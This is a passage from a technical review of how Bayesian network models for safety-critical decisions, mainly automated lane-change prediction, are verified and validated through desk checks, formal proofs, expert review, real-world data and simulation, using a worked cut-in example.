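# Checking Bayesian network models for safety-critical decisions: real-world evidence and simulation

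## Bayesian networks, the decisions they inform and the ways to test them

A Bayesian network is a graph-based model of uncertain quantities and how they depend on one another. Each node stands for one quantity, such as whether a patient has a tumour or whether a nearby driver is about to change lanes, and an arrow from one node to another marks a direct influence. Each node has probabilities that depend on the values of the nodes whose arrows point to it. When a user enters an observation at one node, an algorithm updates the probabilities of the others. Researchers have built such networks for medical diagnosis and treatment planning, airport passenger flow and automated driving, often because they had too little data for other methods but could draw on experts.

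The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, proposed the method as a model of human memory and of reasoning from evidence. Engineers later used it in machines that have to act, where an error in the network can injure someone. Douthwaite (2018), in *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, knew of applications ranging from diagnosis to navigation aboard autonomous systems, but of no published deployment in a directly safety-critical role. He also argued that the usual software standards would miss many of the ways such a system can become hazardous. Those standards concentrate on the code, but much of a Bayesian network's behaviour comes from its probabilities and the data or opinions behind them, so even flawless code can give wrong results if the probabilities are wrong.

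### The graph and its tables

The graph is directed and has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. The network's structure consists of the variables, their possible states and the arrows. Its parameters are the probabilities, usually stored in conditional probability tables. Each table lists the probability of each state of a node for every combination of its parents' states.

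Together the tables fix the probability of every possible combination of values:

P(X1, ..., Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × P(X2 | parents of X2) × ... × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

The vertical bar means "given". A node without parents contributes its unconditional probability. A longer version of this formula holds for any set of variables, with each variable conditioned on all those earlier in the list. The network shortens it by conditioning each variable only on its parents, and leaving out any other earlier variable is an assumption about the world.

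Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, explain the assumption with a fictitious medical case. Metastatic cancer can cause a brain tumour and can raise blood calcium. Either can cause a coma, and a brain tumour can also cause severe headaches. The model has no arrow from cancer to coma because it assumes cancer affects coma only through the tumour and the calcium. Once a doctor knows whether the patient has a tumour and whether their calcium is raised, learning whether they have metastatic cancer does not change the probability of coma, so cancer and coma are conditionally independent given tumour and calcium.

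Five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations of values, so an unrestricted model would need 31 separate probabilities, whereas the network of Coupé and colleagues needs 11. Those 11 can be used to calculate probabilities that nobody asked the experts for directly, such as the 8% probability of a brain tumour before any examination. Severe headaches occur in 80% of patients with a tumour and 60% of those without, so a severe headache raises the probability of a tumour only to about 10.4%.

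### A constructed example: will the other vehicle cut in?

The numbers in this example are invented for easy arithmetic. A car on a multi-lane road monitors a vehicle in the next lane and estimates the probability that it will cut in ahead within the next few seconds. Before any sign appears, that probability is 5%. The vehicle drifts towards the car's lane in 80% of cases where it will cut in and 5% of cases where it will not. Its indicator light is on in 60% and 2% of those cases, respectively. The network has one parent node, "will cut in", with arrows to "drift" and "indicator". By leaving out an arrow between "drift" and "indicator", the modeller assumes that the two signs are independent given whether the vehicle will cut in.

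Suppose the car sees drift and no indicator. The factorisation gives one product for each possibility:

Will cut in: 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.016

Will not cut in: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.04655

The posterior probability, meaning the probability of a cut-in after the evidence has come in, is the first product divided by the sum of the two: 0.016 / 0.06255, or 25.6%. The same calculation covers the other three cases. In 100,000 encounters that matched the network exactly, the counts would be these:

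| Signs | Vehicle cuts in | Vehicle does not | Posterior probability of a cut-in | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and indicator | 2,400 | 95 | 96.2% | Brake hard |
| Drift only | 1,600 | 4,655 | 25.6% | Slow |
| Indicator only | 600 | 1,805 | 24.9% | Slow |
| Neither | 400 | 88,445 | 0.45% | Hold speed |

Drift is sixteen times as common before a cut-in as otherwise, but three out of four vehicles that drift without signalling stay in their lane, because so many more vehicles do not cut in. The 400 cut-ins in the last row are 8% of all cut-ins, and the car has no warning of them even when every number in the network is right.

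### From a probability to an action

The last column of the table follows the rule of slowing when the posterior probability of a cut-in is above 20% and braking hard when it is above 90%. The lower threshold comes from a judgement about how bad each error is. Suppose slowing for a vehicle that stays in its lane has a loss of 1 unit, for delay, discomfort and some risk of being hit from behind, and holding speed when the vehicle cuts in has a loss of 4. The two correct responses have no loss. If p is the probability of a cut-in, slowing has an expected loss of 1 − p and holding speed has an expected loss of 4p. Slowing therefore has the lower expected loss when 4p > 1 − p, or p > 1/5.

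The harms and benefits of hard braking need to be assessed separately. Compared with gentle slowing, hard braking does extra harm if no vehicle cuts in and brings an extra benefit if one does. A 90% probability threshold for hard braking is right if the extra harm is nine times the extra benefit.

A decision network, or influence diagram, includes these judgements in the graph. It is a Bayesian network with added nodes for the available actions and for the value, or utility, of each outcome. The software uses the current posterior probabilities to compute the expected utility of each action, then picks the action with the highest. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023) describes a lane-change system by Schubert that works this way. Its upper layer rates the danger in each lane using a measure called deceleration to safety time. A decision node in the lower layer then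 selects a manoeuvre to recommend to the driver. Schubert assigned a utility by hand to each combination of traffic situation and manoeuvre. These utilities deserve as much scrutiny as the probabilities, although traffic recordings do not contain them.

A model of a single moment also omits what the car observed earlier. A dynamic Bayesian network includes this history by repeating its nodes at successive time steps, with arrows from earlier states to the later ones they influence. In the constructed example, the 25.6% probability after one sighting of drift could be the starting probability for the next step. If the other driver's plans have not changed and the car again detects drift without an indicator, the probability rises to 69.2%. This increase is justified only if the second sighting is new evidence. If both sightings measure the same slow wander, the model is missing a dependency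 between them and the resulting probability is too high.

Researchers have worked on this type of model for driving for decades. Iberraken and Adouane highlight the early BATmobile project by Forbes and colleagues, which used a dynamic network with nodes for sensor readings and for whether another driver intended to change lanes or slow down. Forbes and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an action: a dynamic decision network with actions and utilities at every step, a hand-coded decision tree, and methods that learn from experience. More recently, *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) applies recursive Bayesian filtering to the prediction problem, using each new posterior as the starting point for the next update.

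Some driving networks have outputs that are harder to check than a cut-in. Iberraken and Adouane describe a network for vehicles converging on an intersection that estimates both what a driver intends to do and what is expected of the driver in that situation. Risk here means the probability that the two do not match. A recording shows the manoeuvre that followed but not the intention, so any test of such a network has to use an observable proxy.

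### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Pezze and Young's software-testing textbook describes verification as "a check of consistency between two descriptions", and validation as comparing a description, or a running system, with actual needs. For a Bayesian network, verification means checking whether the model and its software match their specification, and validation means checking whether the model fits the purpose and the part of the world for which people will use it.

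Suppose a programmer types 50% instead of 5% for the chance of drift when no cut-in is coming. The software then returns 3.3% for drift alone, and the car holds its speed. A colleague can find this error with the specification and a calculator, without observing any traffic. This kind of check is called verification. Suppose instead that the software implements the specification correctly, but drivers in a certain city signal before only a third of their cut-ins, not the 60% given in the specification. Comparing the code with the specification will not reveal this mismatch, so somebody has to observe drivers in that city.

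Writers differ on what counts as verification and what counts as validation. In *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)*, Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy (2019) count a network's fit to data as verification and reserve "validation" for its predictive accuracy. Under Pezze and Young's distinction, comparing a network with data is validation, because data are observations of the world. The choice of word matters less than the mistake it can hide, which is to treat a successful check of the software as evidence that the network represents traffic correctly.

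The definition should also include the network's purpose, because a network good enough to suggest a lane change to an attentive driver, who can ignore a poor suggestion, may not be good enough to brake the car by itself.

### What there is to validate

Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013) wrote *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* after using expert opinion to build a network of passenger processing at Australian airports. They argue that a valid model correctly describes both a system's output and the mechanism that produces it, so they object to treating validity as a single test of fit. They recommend testing the structure, the division of each variable into states and the parameters separately, before testing the overall behaviour.

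For a network that informs decisions, a slightly different division is more useful, with four objects of validation.

The structure comes first, and it includes the states of the variables. In the cut-in example, "drift" is a yes-or-no variable, but a real vehicle's lateral speed varies continuously. Someone chose the speed at which drift begins, and a different choice would change both the 80% and the 5%. The structure also has no arrow between drift and indicator, and leaving it out could be a mistake.

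The five parameters are the starting probability of 5% and two probabilities for each sign. Some matter more than others. For example, if the starting probability were 3%, drift alone would raise it to only 16.8%, and the car would no longer slow down.

The network's predictions are the posterior probabilities it outputs. They are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies. For example, of all the vehicles to which the network gave about a 25% probability of cutting in, about a quarter should have done so.

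Decisions also depend on all of these and on the costs. If a missed cut-in were only twice as bad as a needless slowing, the threshold would be 33%, and the car would slow too often even with perfect predictions. But decisions can tolerate a good deal of error. The network can produce only four posterior probabilities, and the choice between slowing and holding speed is the same for any cost ratio from just over 3 to 1 up to about 221 to 1.

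Pitchforth and Mengersen advise examining a network's parts before its behaviour, which is practical because errors in the parts can cancel out. For example, a network might put the prior probability of a cut-in at 10% when the true figure is 5%, and the probability of drift without a cut-in at 10.6% when the true figure is also 5%. Given drift alone, it puts the probability of a cut-in at 25.5%, which is almost exactly right, and given drift with an indicator, it gives the correct 96.2%. Testers who had collected only cases with drift would pass it. But given an indicator alone, it gives 42.7% instead of 24.9%. Comparing its probability tables directly with traffic counts would have revealed both errors at once.

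### Where to test it

Engineers can test a driving model in four main settings. In a replay test, they run the model on recorded data, where its output cannot change what happens next. In a closed-course test, a physical vehicle drives on a track or a closed road with staged traffic. In a public-road test, a physical vehicle drives among ordinary drivers. In simulation, a computer generates some or all of the situation.

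In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that they have validated their systems through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one of the underlying proposals, calls this "multi-pillar validation" and adds that manufacturers must document a safety case, an organised argument that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. The rules apply to complete driving systems, whatever kind of model they use.

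Several things about a setting can be real or artificial independently of one another, so sorting the settings into "real" and "simulated" and trusting the real ones does not work.

| Setting | Car under test | Surrounding traffic | Can the traffic respond to the model's actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None; the model receives recorded data | Real, but in the past | No |
| Closed course | Real | Staged | Within the limits of the script |
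| Public road | Real | Real | Yes |
| Simulation | Usually simulated | Simulated, or copied from recordings | Only as the simulator's programmers provided |

Even these rows overlap. If the model runs silently in a car that a human is driving, the test takes place on a public road but is effectively a replay, because the model's output has no effect. A simulation that copies its traffic from recordings is also partly a replay, because the recorded vehicles don't react to the simulated car. If the simulated car brakes, the recorded vehicle behind it can keep its original speed and drive through it.

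Each setting supports some conclusions about the cut-in network better than others. A recording might show a vehicle drifting towards the car, the human driver holding speed, and the vehicle moving back. The network would have put the probability of a cut-in at 25.6%, and the car would have slowed. A simple score would give the network a 1-unit penalty for slowing needlessly, but slowing would have opened a gap that the other driver might have taken. Such recordings are fair evidence of how often vehicles cut in on a car that holds its speed. They can't show what would have happened if the car had slowed, so they test the network's predictions much better than its decisions. Old patient records have the same limitation in medicine, because they show only what happened under the treatment the doctors chose.

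On a track, the car can act and the staged vehicle can respond, but the testers decide how often a cut-in occurs. Suppose they stage one in half of the runs to save time, and the hired driver drifts and signals just as ordinary drivers do. About 87% of the runs with drift alone will then end in a cut-in, and the network's estimate of 25.6% will look badly wrong even though it is right for the road. If an engineer "corrected" the starting probability to 50%, the car's estimate on the road would come within a few percentage points of the threshold for braking hard every time it detected drift alone. The track is still a good place to test whether the sensors pick up the drift in time and whether the brakes respond as the software assumes.

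Simulation is used partly because other ways of checking a system can be impractical. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, may be infeasible for systems this complex, and that real-world testing may be too dangerous. Iberraken and Adouane knew of no public data set of real emergencies on which anyone had tested decision algorithms, and they suggested generating collisions in simulation. However, simulated tests can be circular. If a programmer gives the simulated drivers an 80% chance of drifting and a 60% chance of signalling before a cut-in, the cut-in network will be perfectly calibrated in that simulator, but the result will provide no evidence about human drivers.

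Driving on public roads is free of these particular distortions. But the events that matter most are rare there, and nobody may deliberately cause them among people who have not agreed to take part.

A network can therefore succeed in one setting because of conditions specific to that setting, such as the frequency of cut-ins, traffic that could not react, or simulated drivers built on the modeller's own assumptions. That success justifies trusting the network on the roads where the car will drive only if the conditions it relied on also hold there.

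## Checks that need no real-world data

Desk checks, such as the one that catches the mistyped drift probability, can start before anybody records traffic or drives a test car. Some test whether the software computes what the network implies. Others compare the network itself with a written requirement, the literature or expert belief. Comparing a network with the literature or expert belief is weak validation, but for many networks nobody has anything better.

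### Does the software compute the network correctly?

For the cut-in network, a tester can calculate all four posterior probabilities by hand and compare them with the program's output. Larger networks need an inference algorithm. An exact algorithm returns the probabilities that the tables imply, apart from rounding. One standard exact method, the jointree or junction tree, groups variables into overlapping clusters and passes partial results between them. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) gives its running time as exponential in the size of the largest cluster. A few extra arrows can enlarge that cluster enough to make exact inference too slow for a moving car.

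Developers then turn to approximation. Douthwaite distinguishes sampling algorithms, whose error varies randomly from run to run, from variational algorithms, which give a repeatable answer within a known limit. Random error can change a decision that depends on a threshold. Suppose the cut-in program estimated its posterior by generating 1,000 imaginary encounters from the network and keeping those with drift and no indicator. It would keep about 63, and in about one run in six, no more than 20% of those would be cut-ins. The car would then hold its speed, although the exact answer is 25.6%. A tester who ran the program once would probably not see this error. With 10,000 encounters, it would occur in less than one run in a thousand.

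Douthwaite expects safety engineers to prefer exact inference when the network is small enough. But if a system keeps learning after release, new arrows can make its network too large for exact inference after testing has ended.

Exact algorithms can also go wrong when implemented in code. Multiplying 110 probabilities of 0.001 gives 10^-330, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. A dynamic network that runs for long enough can produce numbers this small and end up dividing zero by zero, so programmers add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, or rescale the numbers at every step. A more ordinary mistake is reading a table in the wrong order, so that the probabilities for "will cut in" are used as those for "will not". The simplest automatic check, that the probabilities for each case add up to 100%, doesn't catch this mistake because they still do.

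The program that runs in the vehicle often differs from the network an expert built in a desktop tool. Engineers who move the network into a car, as Daimler's did, may have to rewrite the code or store the probabilities less precisely. For example, if a small processor can hold probabilities only in steps of 1/32, the posterior for an indicator alone falls from 24.9% to 20.2%, but the car still takes the same action in all four cases.

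In *Reasoning About Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Chan and Darwiche give an algorithm that tests this kind of equivalence without trying every input. It applies to naive Bayes classifiers, which, like the cut-in network, have a single parent node with an arrow to each sign. The algorithm determines whether two such classifiers always reach the same decision and, if not, where they differ. Chan and Darwiche also calculate how much the entries of a table can change before any decision changes.

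For a dynamic network, a comparison of the design model with the deployed one has to cover sequences of observations, because models that are equivalent at a single moment can lead to different decisions over time. If the car detects an indicator without drift three times in a row and treats each detection as new evidence, the original network gives a probability of 93.0% and the car brakes hard. With the rounded network, the probability is 78.5% and the car only slows.

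### Proving a property for every possible input

Four combinations of signs are easy to check one by one, but 22 yes-or-no signs have 4,194,304 combinations. Formal verification can prove a property for all of them without checking each one. The usual approach is to set aside the exact posterior and treat the network and its threshold as a classifier that gives one decision for each combination of signs.

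*Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) gives an algorithm for turning these classifiers into decision diagrams, which are flow charts that check one sign at a time and end in a decision. The algorithm fixes the values of some signs and finds the smaller classifier that remains for the others. When two sets of values leave the same classifier, it merges their branches. The finished diagram gives the same decision as the network for every input, and it can be exponentially smaller than a tree with a branch for each case. The diagram for the choice between slowing and holding speed has only two checks. The first is whether the vehicle is drifting. If it is, the car slows. If not, the second check is whether the indicator is on, and the car slows if it is and holds speed if it isn't.

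*Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), by the same three researchers, had shown that an engineer can use such a diagram to prove properties of the classifier, with case studies from medical diagnosis and educational assessment. Experts often expect a classifier to be monotone. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) defines this as meaning that adding signs never turns a positive decision into a negative one. Proving monotonicity directly from a network is hard. Van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders established how hard in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks* (2004), so they used an approximate algorithm, which they tried on a real network. With a decision diagram, the time needed to prove monotonicity grows only with the square of the diagram's size.

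In the cut-in example, the check consists of four comparisons. When there are no signs, adding either drift or an indicator changes "hold speed" to "slow". When one sign is already present, adding the other either keeps the car slowing or makes it brake hard. No addition makes the car less cautious, so the network is monotone. The table below repeats the check for two faulty versions of the network. One has the two indicator probabilities, 60% and 2%, swapped. The other has the earlier typing error, 50% instead of 5% for drift without a cut-in. The last column tests a separate rule, that the car must at least slow whenever the vehicle drifts.

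| Version of the network | Drift and indicator | Drift only | Indicator only | Neither | Monotone? | Slows for every drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | 96.2% | 25.6% | 24.9% | 0.45% | Yes | Yes |
| Indicator probabilities swapped | 2.7% | 67.4% | 0.04% | 2.6% | No | No |
| Drift probability mistyped | 71.6% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 0.85% | Yes | No |

The swapped version fails because the car stops slowing when a drifting vehicle starts to signal. The typing error leaves the network monotone, so only the rule about drift exposes it. A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, and its result also depends on the threshold. If weighing the consequences differently raised the threshold to 33%, the car would slow only when the vehicle was both drifting and signalling, so even the correct network would break the rule about drift.

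Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, automated both kinds of check. They compile the network into a decision diagram, rewrite the diagram as a logical formula, and add the opposite of what they want to prove. For the rule about drift, the opposite would be "the vehicle drifts and the car holds its speed". A program called a SAT solver then searches for values that make the combined formula true. If the solver proves that none exist, the rule holds for every input. Otherwise, the values it finds are a counterexample that an engineer can show to an expert.

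The monotonicity test joins three copies of the network, sets one variable to a low, a middle and a high value across the copies, and searches for a decision that changes and then changes back. The test accepts a steady change in either direction and only works on variables with at least three values, so it would not catch the swapped indicator. An engineer who knows the correct direction has to add it as a rule.

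Stepka and colleagues then trained ten networks to judge loan applicants from a set of 10,000 credit records and checked them against 11 rules. None met all 11, and five met none. Accuracy on held-out data did not reveal these failures. One network met seven rules and classified 72.3% of the test cases correctly, while another met no rules and classified 72.4% correctly. The network that met seven rules failed a monotonicity check that seven others passed. For an applicant with high net worth, no debt and an excellent payment history, its decision changed and then changed back as assets rose.

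Sometimes a check fails because the requirement is wrong, not the network. Suppose the cut-in network recorded how long the indicator had been on. Its cut-in estimate might correctly rise over the first few seconds and fall after half a minute, because by then the driver has probably forgotten to switch the indicator off. A monotonicity check would report a violation, and the engineer would need to correct the requirement.

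Network size was long the main obstacle. Stepka and colleagues tested ALARM, a widely used network for monitoring patients in intensive care, with 37 nodes and 509 parameters. Compiling it took 220 seconds, and each check after that took 6.6 seconds on average. Zhang and Darwiche have since made compilation much faster. Their algorithm stops exploring a branch once the remaining signs can no longer affect the decision. For example, once the car has detected drift, the indicator can't change the decision. The algorithm solved 492 of 554 test problems within four hours each, while the 2019 method of Shih and colleagues solved 166. The solving time for one problem with 22 signs fell from more than three hours to 12 seconds. The new method also handles more than two possible decisions, which is necessary for a car that chooses between holding speed, slowing and braking hard.

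Compiled classifiers can also supply reasons that an expert can judge. In an example from Zhang and Darwiche, an invented network assigns disease type 2 to a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate. The first two findings are enough for that decision, whatever the heart rate. A doctor who disagrees with that reason has found a fault in the network without using patient records.

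### Which probabilities would meet a requirement?

All these proofs take the numbers in the tables as given, although often nobody knows them well. In *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*, Salmani and Katoen (2021) instead leave some table entries as unknowns and calculate which values would satisfy a requirement.

In one example, a farmer tests a cow for pregnancy with a urine test, which misses 36% of pregnancies, and a blood test, which misses 27%. If both are negative, the probability that the cow is pregnant is still about 45%, and the farmer wants it below 20%. Replacing only the urine test would require one that misses no more than about 11% of pregnancies, while replacing only the blood test would require one that misses no more than about 8%. The requirement depends on the product of the two miss rates, which has to fall from 0.097 to about 0.030, so two tests that each miss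 17% would also meet it. Varying one number at a time would not have revealed this option.

The method turns the network into a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. Here is how it applies to the cut-in network.

1. From the starting state, the chain moves to "will cut in" with probability x or to "will not" with probability 1 − x.
2. It then moves to "drift" or "no drift". After "will not", drift has probability y. After "will cut in", it keeps its 80%.
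3. It moves to "indicator" or "no indicator" with the probabilities in the table.
4. If the car has seen drift and no indicator, every path that contradicts this evidence leads back to the start. The chain therefore keeps trying until it produces an encounter that fits. The probability that this encounter is a cut-in is the posterior probability.

The requirement that the car slow for drift alone becomes

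0.32x / (0.32x + 0.98y(1 − x)) > 0.20

With x at its original 5%, y can be as high as 6.8%, and with y at 5%, x has to be at least 3.7%. If cut-ins were more common, the network could meet the requirement with more false drifts, so the values that meet it form a region with a sloping edge.

The region is easy to draw for two unknowns, but for many, Salmani and Katoen use an algorithm called parameter lifting, which tests whole blocks of values together. *Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023), a follow-up about meeting a requirement with a small change to the tables, describes the steps. The algorithm first treats every occurrence of an unknown as if it could vary separately. It then replaces each one with a choice between its lowest and highest value in the block, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the result. If x lies between 4% and 6% and y between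 3% and 5%, the posterior for drift alone lies between 21.4% and 41.0%, so the whole block passes. If x lies between 3% and 5% and y between 4% and 6%, the posterior lies between 14.4% and 30.1%, which doesn't settle whether the block passes, so the algorithm cuts it into smaller blocks and tries again.

On ALARM, Salmani and Katoen classified 99% of the possible values of two unknowns that appeared in 26 rows of three tables. In other networks with up to 853 unknowns, their prototype found values that met a requirement. The general problem is very hard, so one can't expect such results for every network. They left dynamic networks to future work, which is a real gap for driving because most serious models there have a time dimension.

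The result shows how accurately a team has to know each number, but not what the number is. If the team estimates from traffic counts that false drifts are somewhere between 4% and 9%, it knows that the car might fail to slow when it should and that more counting is worth the money.

### Deciding how much checking each part needs

Few teams can check every number in a large network to the same standard. Much of Douthwaite's thesis is about where to focus the effort. He wrote it at York with the defence company BAE Systems, with unmanned aircraft that monitor their own faults in mind. He starts from six viewpoints on a system.

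- The data viewpoint covers how people collected, processed and stored the data behind the network.
- The model viewpoint covers the structure, the parameters and the assumptions behind them.
- The computational viewpoint covers the learning and inference algorithms.
- The technology viewpoint covers the choice of tools and the risks that come with it.
- The operational viewpoint covers the place of use, including climate, population and maintenance.
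- The implementation viewpoint covers ordinary software and hardware, which existing standards already address.

A reference model then lists the objects under each viewpoint and the interactions between them. Douthwaite thinks the interactions may be the most treacherous source of errors. A sampling algorithm may work well on one network and poorly on another, so a team that approves the algorithm and the network separately can still have a faulty system. He derives general verification and validation objectives from the reference model. A team then turns these into specific objectives for its own system and matches them with evidence.

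Douthwaite ranks each network, and each variable within it, by criticality. He first assigns it to a category according to how much authority it has over what the system does. For variables, he bases this on a modified sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a change in one part affects the result. He then combines authority with the severity of a possible failure to get a criticality index. More critical parts have more compulsory objectives and need tighter statistical confidence in their numbers. In the cut-in network, the 2% probability of an indicator without a cut-in would rank high, because the car stops slowing for an indicator alone if the figure is above 2.7%. The 80% probability of drift before a cut-in could fall to 59% without changing any action.

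Douthwaite tried the whole method on an example medical system with ALARM as its diagnostic network. He listed how the system's parts could fail and the consequences, rated the variables, and varied the objectives and evidence accordingly. The case study shows that someone who knows the method can carry it out on a network of realistic size. It did not test whether using his objectives would help other engineers find faults they would otherwise miss. He also could not draw on operational experience, given the lack of published safety-critical deployments.

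### Tests for networks that experts built

Douthwaite's objectives still need evidence, but there may be no data set for a network based on opinion. Modellers usually ask the experts who helped build the network whether they agree with it. Pitchforth and Mengersen consider this necessary but not sufficient. They borrowed a wider set of tests from psychometrics, where researchers have long had to validate measurements of things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. They illustrated the tests with their airport network.

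| Test of validity | Question | Airport example |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network have a place in the existing literature? | Research on terminals, wayfinding and security |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Baggage delivery time affects the time spent collecting bags, by about the right amount |
| Content | Does it contain all the relevant factors and states, and only those? | It includes every factor that the regulating bodies consider important |
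| Concurrent | Does part of it behave like the same part of a related network? | A customer satisfaction network for the same airport shares some of its nodes |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | It should resemble a model of cargo passing through a seaport |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | It should not resemble a model of students' progress through school |
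| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system does? | With no passengers, it should be certain that none pass through |

Some of these questions need no expertise. For example, anyone can see that a node with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people" has no state for exactly twelve. Extreme conditions are nearly as simple to test. If the lane beside the car is empty, the probability of a cut-in from it should be zero. Trying this on the cut-in network would show that it cannot represent an empty lane.

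Pitchforth and Mengersen call face validity the weakest test, particularly when the experts who supplied the opinions also judge the result, because people rarely disagree with their own opinions. They recommend splitting the experts into one group that builds the network and another that judges it. If there are too few experts for that, a modeller can ask them to assess their answers from a rival's point of view. The modeller can also run a blind test, showing the judges several versions of the network and asking them to pick out the genuine one.

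The tests differ in strength. Almost any airport network will look different from a model of school careers, so passing that comparison means little. Discriminant validity is informative only when the other model comes from a closely related field, and Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend working towards such comparisons. Predictive validity is potentially the strongest test, but without data they allow a comparison with a hypothetical model, built from case studies or from walking through a scenario with experts. This can expose odd behaviour, but it still compares two sets of beliefs, so a reader who sees "predictive validity" in a report should ask whether the team compared the model with data or with a hypothetical model.

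In this framework, validity accumulates over many tests, and there is no single point at which a network passes. The paper's examples show how the questions apply to an airport, but the full application is left to later work, so the paper gives no evidence that networks that score better on these tests make better predictions.

### When experts and earlier models share a mistake

Thieme and Utne's network, which models people working with an autonomous underwater vehicle, is a hard case for this approach because such vehicles are lost too rarely to give reliable frequencies, and mission logs contain little evidence of an operator's state of mind. Thieme and Utne justified their network by pointing to the literature and to the network's similarity to earlier models. These are mainly what Pitchforth and Mengersen call nomological and convergent validity.

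There is a reasonable argument for trusting a network that agrees with the published literature. The literature records many people's experience with many systems, so a modeller who departs from it without a reason is more likely to be wrong than the literature is. If several teams have independently identified the same influences on an operator's performance, a new network that includes those influences has some support.

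The argument depends heavily on the earlier models having been built independently. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of overlooking some important influence. If four teams work separately, the chance that all four overlook it is 0.16%. If three of them start from the model that the other one published, the chance is close to 20%, even though the four models agree just as well. Experts who trained together or read the same accident reports can also share an error. Resemblance to earlier models is therefore much weaker evidence until someone has traced where those models got their variables and numbers.

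Formal proofs have the same problem, because people also write the requirements. Douthwaite gives the example of the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander. Its software ran exactly as its designers intended, but they had used too simple a model of its motion through the atmosphere, and the lander was lost. Similarly, if the experts who specify the cut-in network all believe that drivers nearly always signal, they will write that belief into both the probability tables and the rules for checking them, so the tables will pass every check even if the belief is wrong.

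Desk checks can still reject a bad network. The swapped indicator probabilities are wrong however often cut-ins occur, and a node with no state for exactly twelve people is wrong for any airport. If the requirement is sound, the faults these tests find are real, although a shared error can hide others. The most useful desk test for a network like Thieme and Utne's is therefore one it could plausibly fail, such as a review by operators from a different organisation who know the vehicle but did not help build the network.

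## Validating the structure

Reviewers can suggest that a network lacks an important influence. Observations can often show whether they are right, because every graph implies that certain quantities vary independently of each other, and anyone with suitable records can check this.

### What an arrow means

An arrow allows for a direct influence but does not require one. If the cut-in network had an arrow from "drift" to "indicator", the indicator's table could still hold the same numbers for drifting and non-drifting vehicles, and the network would behave as if the arrow were absent. Leaving the arrow out rules out that direct influence, whatever numbers the tables hold. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies the missing arrows as the ones that carry the causal information.

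In a Bayesian network, each variable is assumed to be independent, given the values of its parents, of every other variable that cannot be reached by following arrows from it. Modellers have good reasons to accept such assumptions, because each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the size of a node's table, and they must then estimate twice as many numbers from the same records. But each missing arrow is an assumption that can be wrong even when every number in the tables is correct.

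Suppose that drift and an indicator occur together in 1% of the vehicles that do not cut in. Taken singly, drift still occurs in 5% of these vehicles and an indicator in 2%, exactly as the tables have it. Independence would put the two together in only 5% × 2% = 0.1%. When the car detects both signs, the correct products are these:

Will cut in: 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.024

Will not cut in: 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095

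The true posterior probability is 0.024 / 0.0335, or 71.6%. The network gives 96.2%, so the car brakes hard even though the true probability is well below the 90% threshold for hard braking.

| Signs | Share of vehicles that stay: network | Share of vehicles that stay: actual | Posterior: network | Posterior: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and indicator | 0.1% | 1% | 96.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift only | 4.9% | 4% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
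| Indicator only | 1.9% | 1% | 24.9% | 38.7% |
| Neither | 93.1% | 94% | 0.45% | 0.45% |

The network implies that, in 100,000 encounters, the car would brake hard for 95 vehicles that stay in their lane, but the actual number would be 950. A tester who compared each of the five parameters with traffic counts would find nothing wrong.

Real risk models have the same problem. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, warn that treating rain intensity and road friction as independent could underestimate the risk. Leaving out a dependency can also make the estimate too high, as it does for the cut-in, so missing arrows don't consistently raise or lower the estimated risk.

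### Testing for a missing arrow

A conditional independence test checks one missing arrow at a time. For the cut-in network, the tester takes the vehicles that did not cut in and counts how many drifted, how many signalled, and how many did both. The tester then compares the last count with the number expected if the two signs were independent. Among 1,000 such vehicles, the expected number with both signs is 1 if the signs are independent and 10 under the dependency described above. If the tester rejects independence when 4 or more vehicles show both signs, the test will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time when the signs are independent, and will miss the dependency about 1% of the time when it exists. The tester then repeats the comparison for the vehicles that did cut in.

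With only 100 vehicles that stayed in their lane, more than a third of samples would contain none with both signs, even though the dependency was there. So a test that finds no dependency supports the missing arrow only if the sample was large enough to reveal one. In large networks, false alarms are also a problem. ALARM, the intensive-care network, has 37 nodes and 46 arrows, which leaves 620 pairs of nodes without an arrow. Testing each pair once at the 1% level would produce about six false alarms even if the graph were perfect.

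The other common approach gives the whole graph a score. More arrows can never make the best possible fit to a data set worse, so a score based on fit alone would favour connecting everything to everything. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, subtracts a penalty for each parameter:

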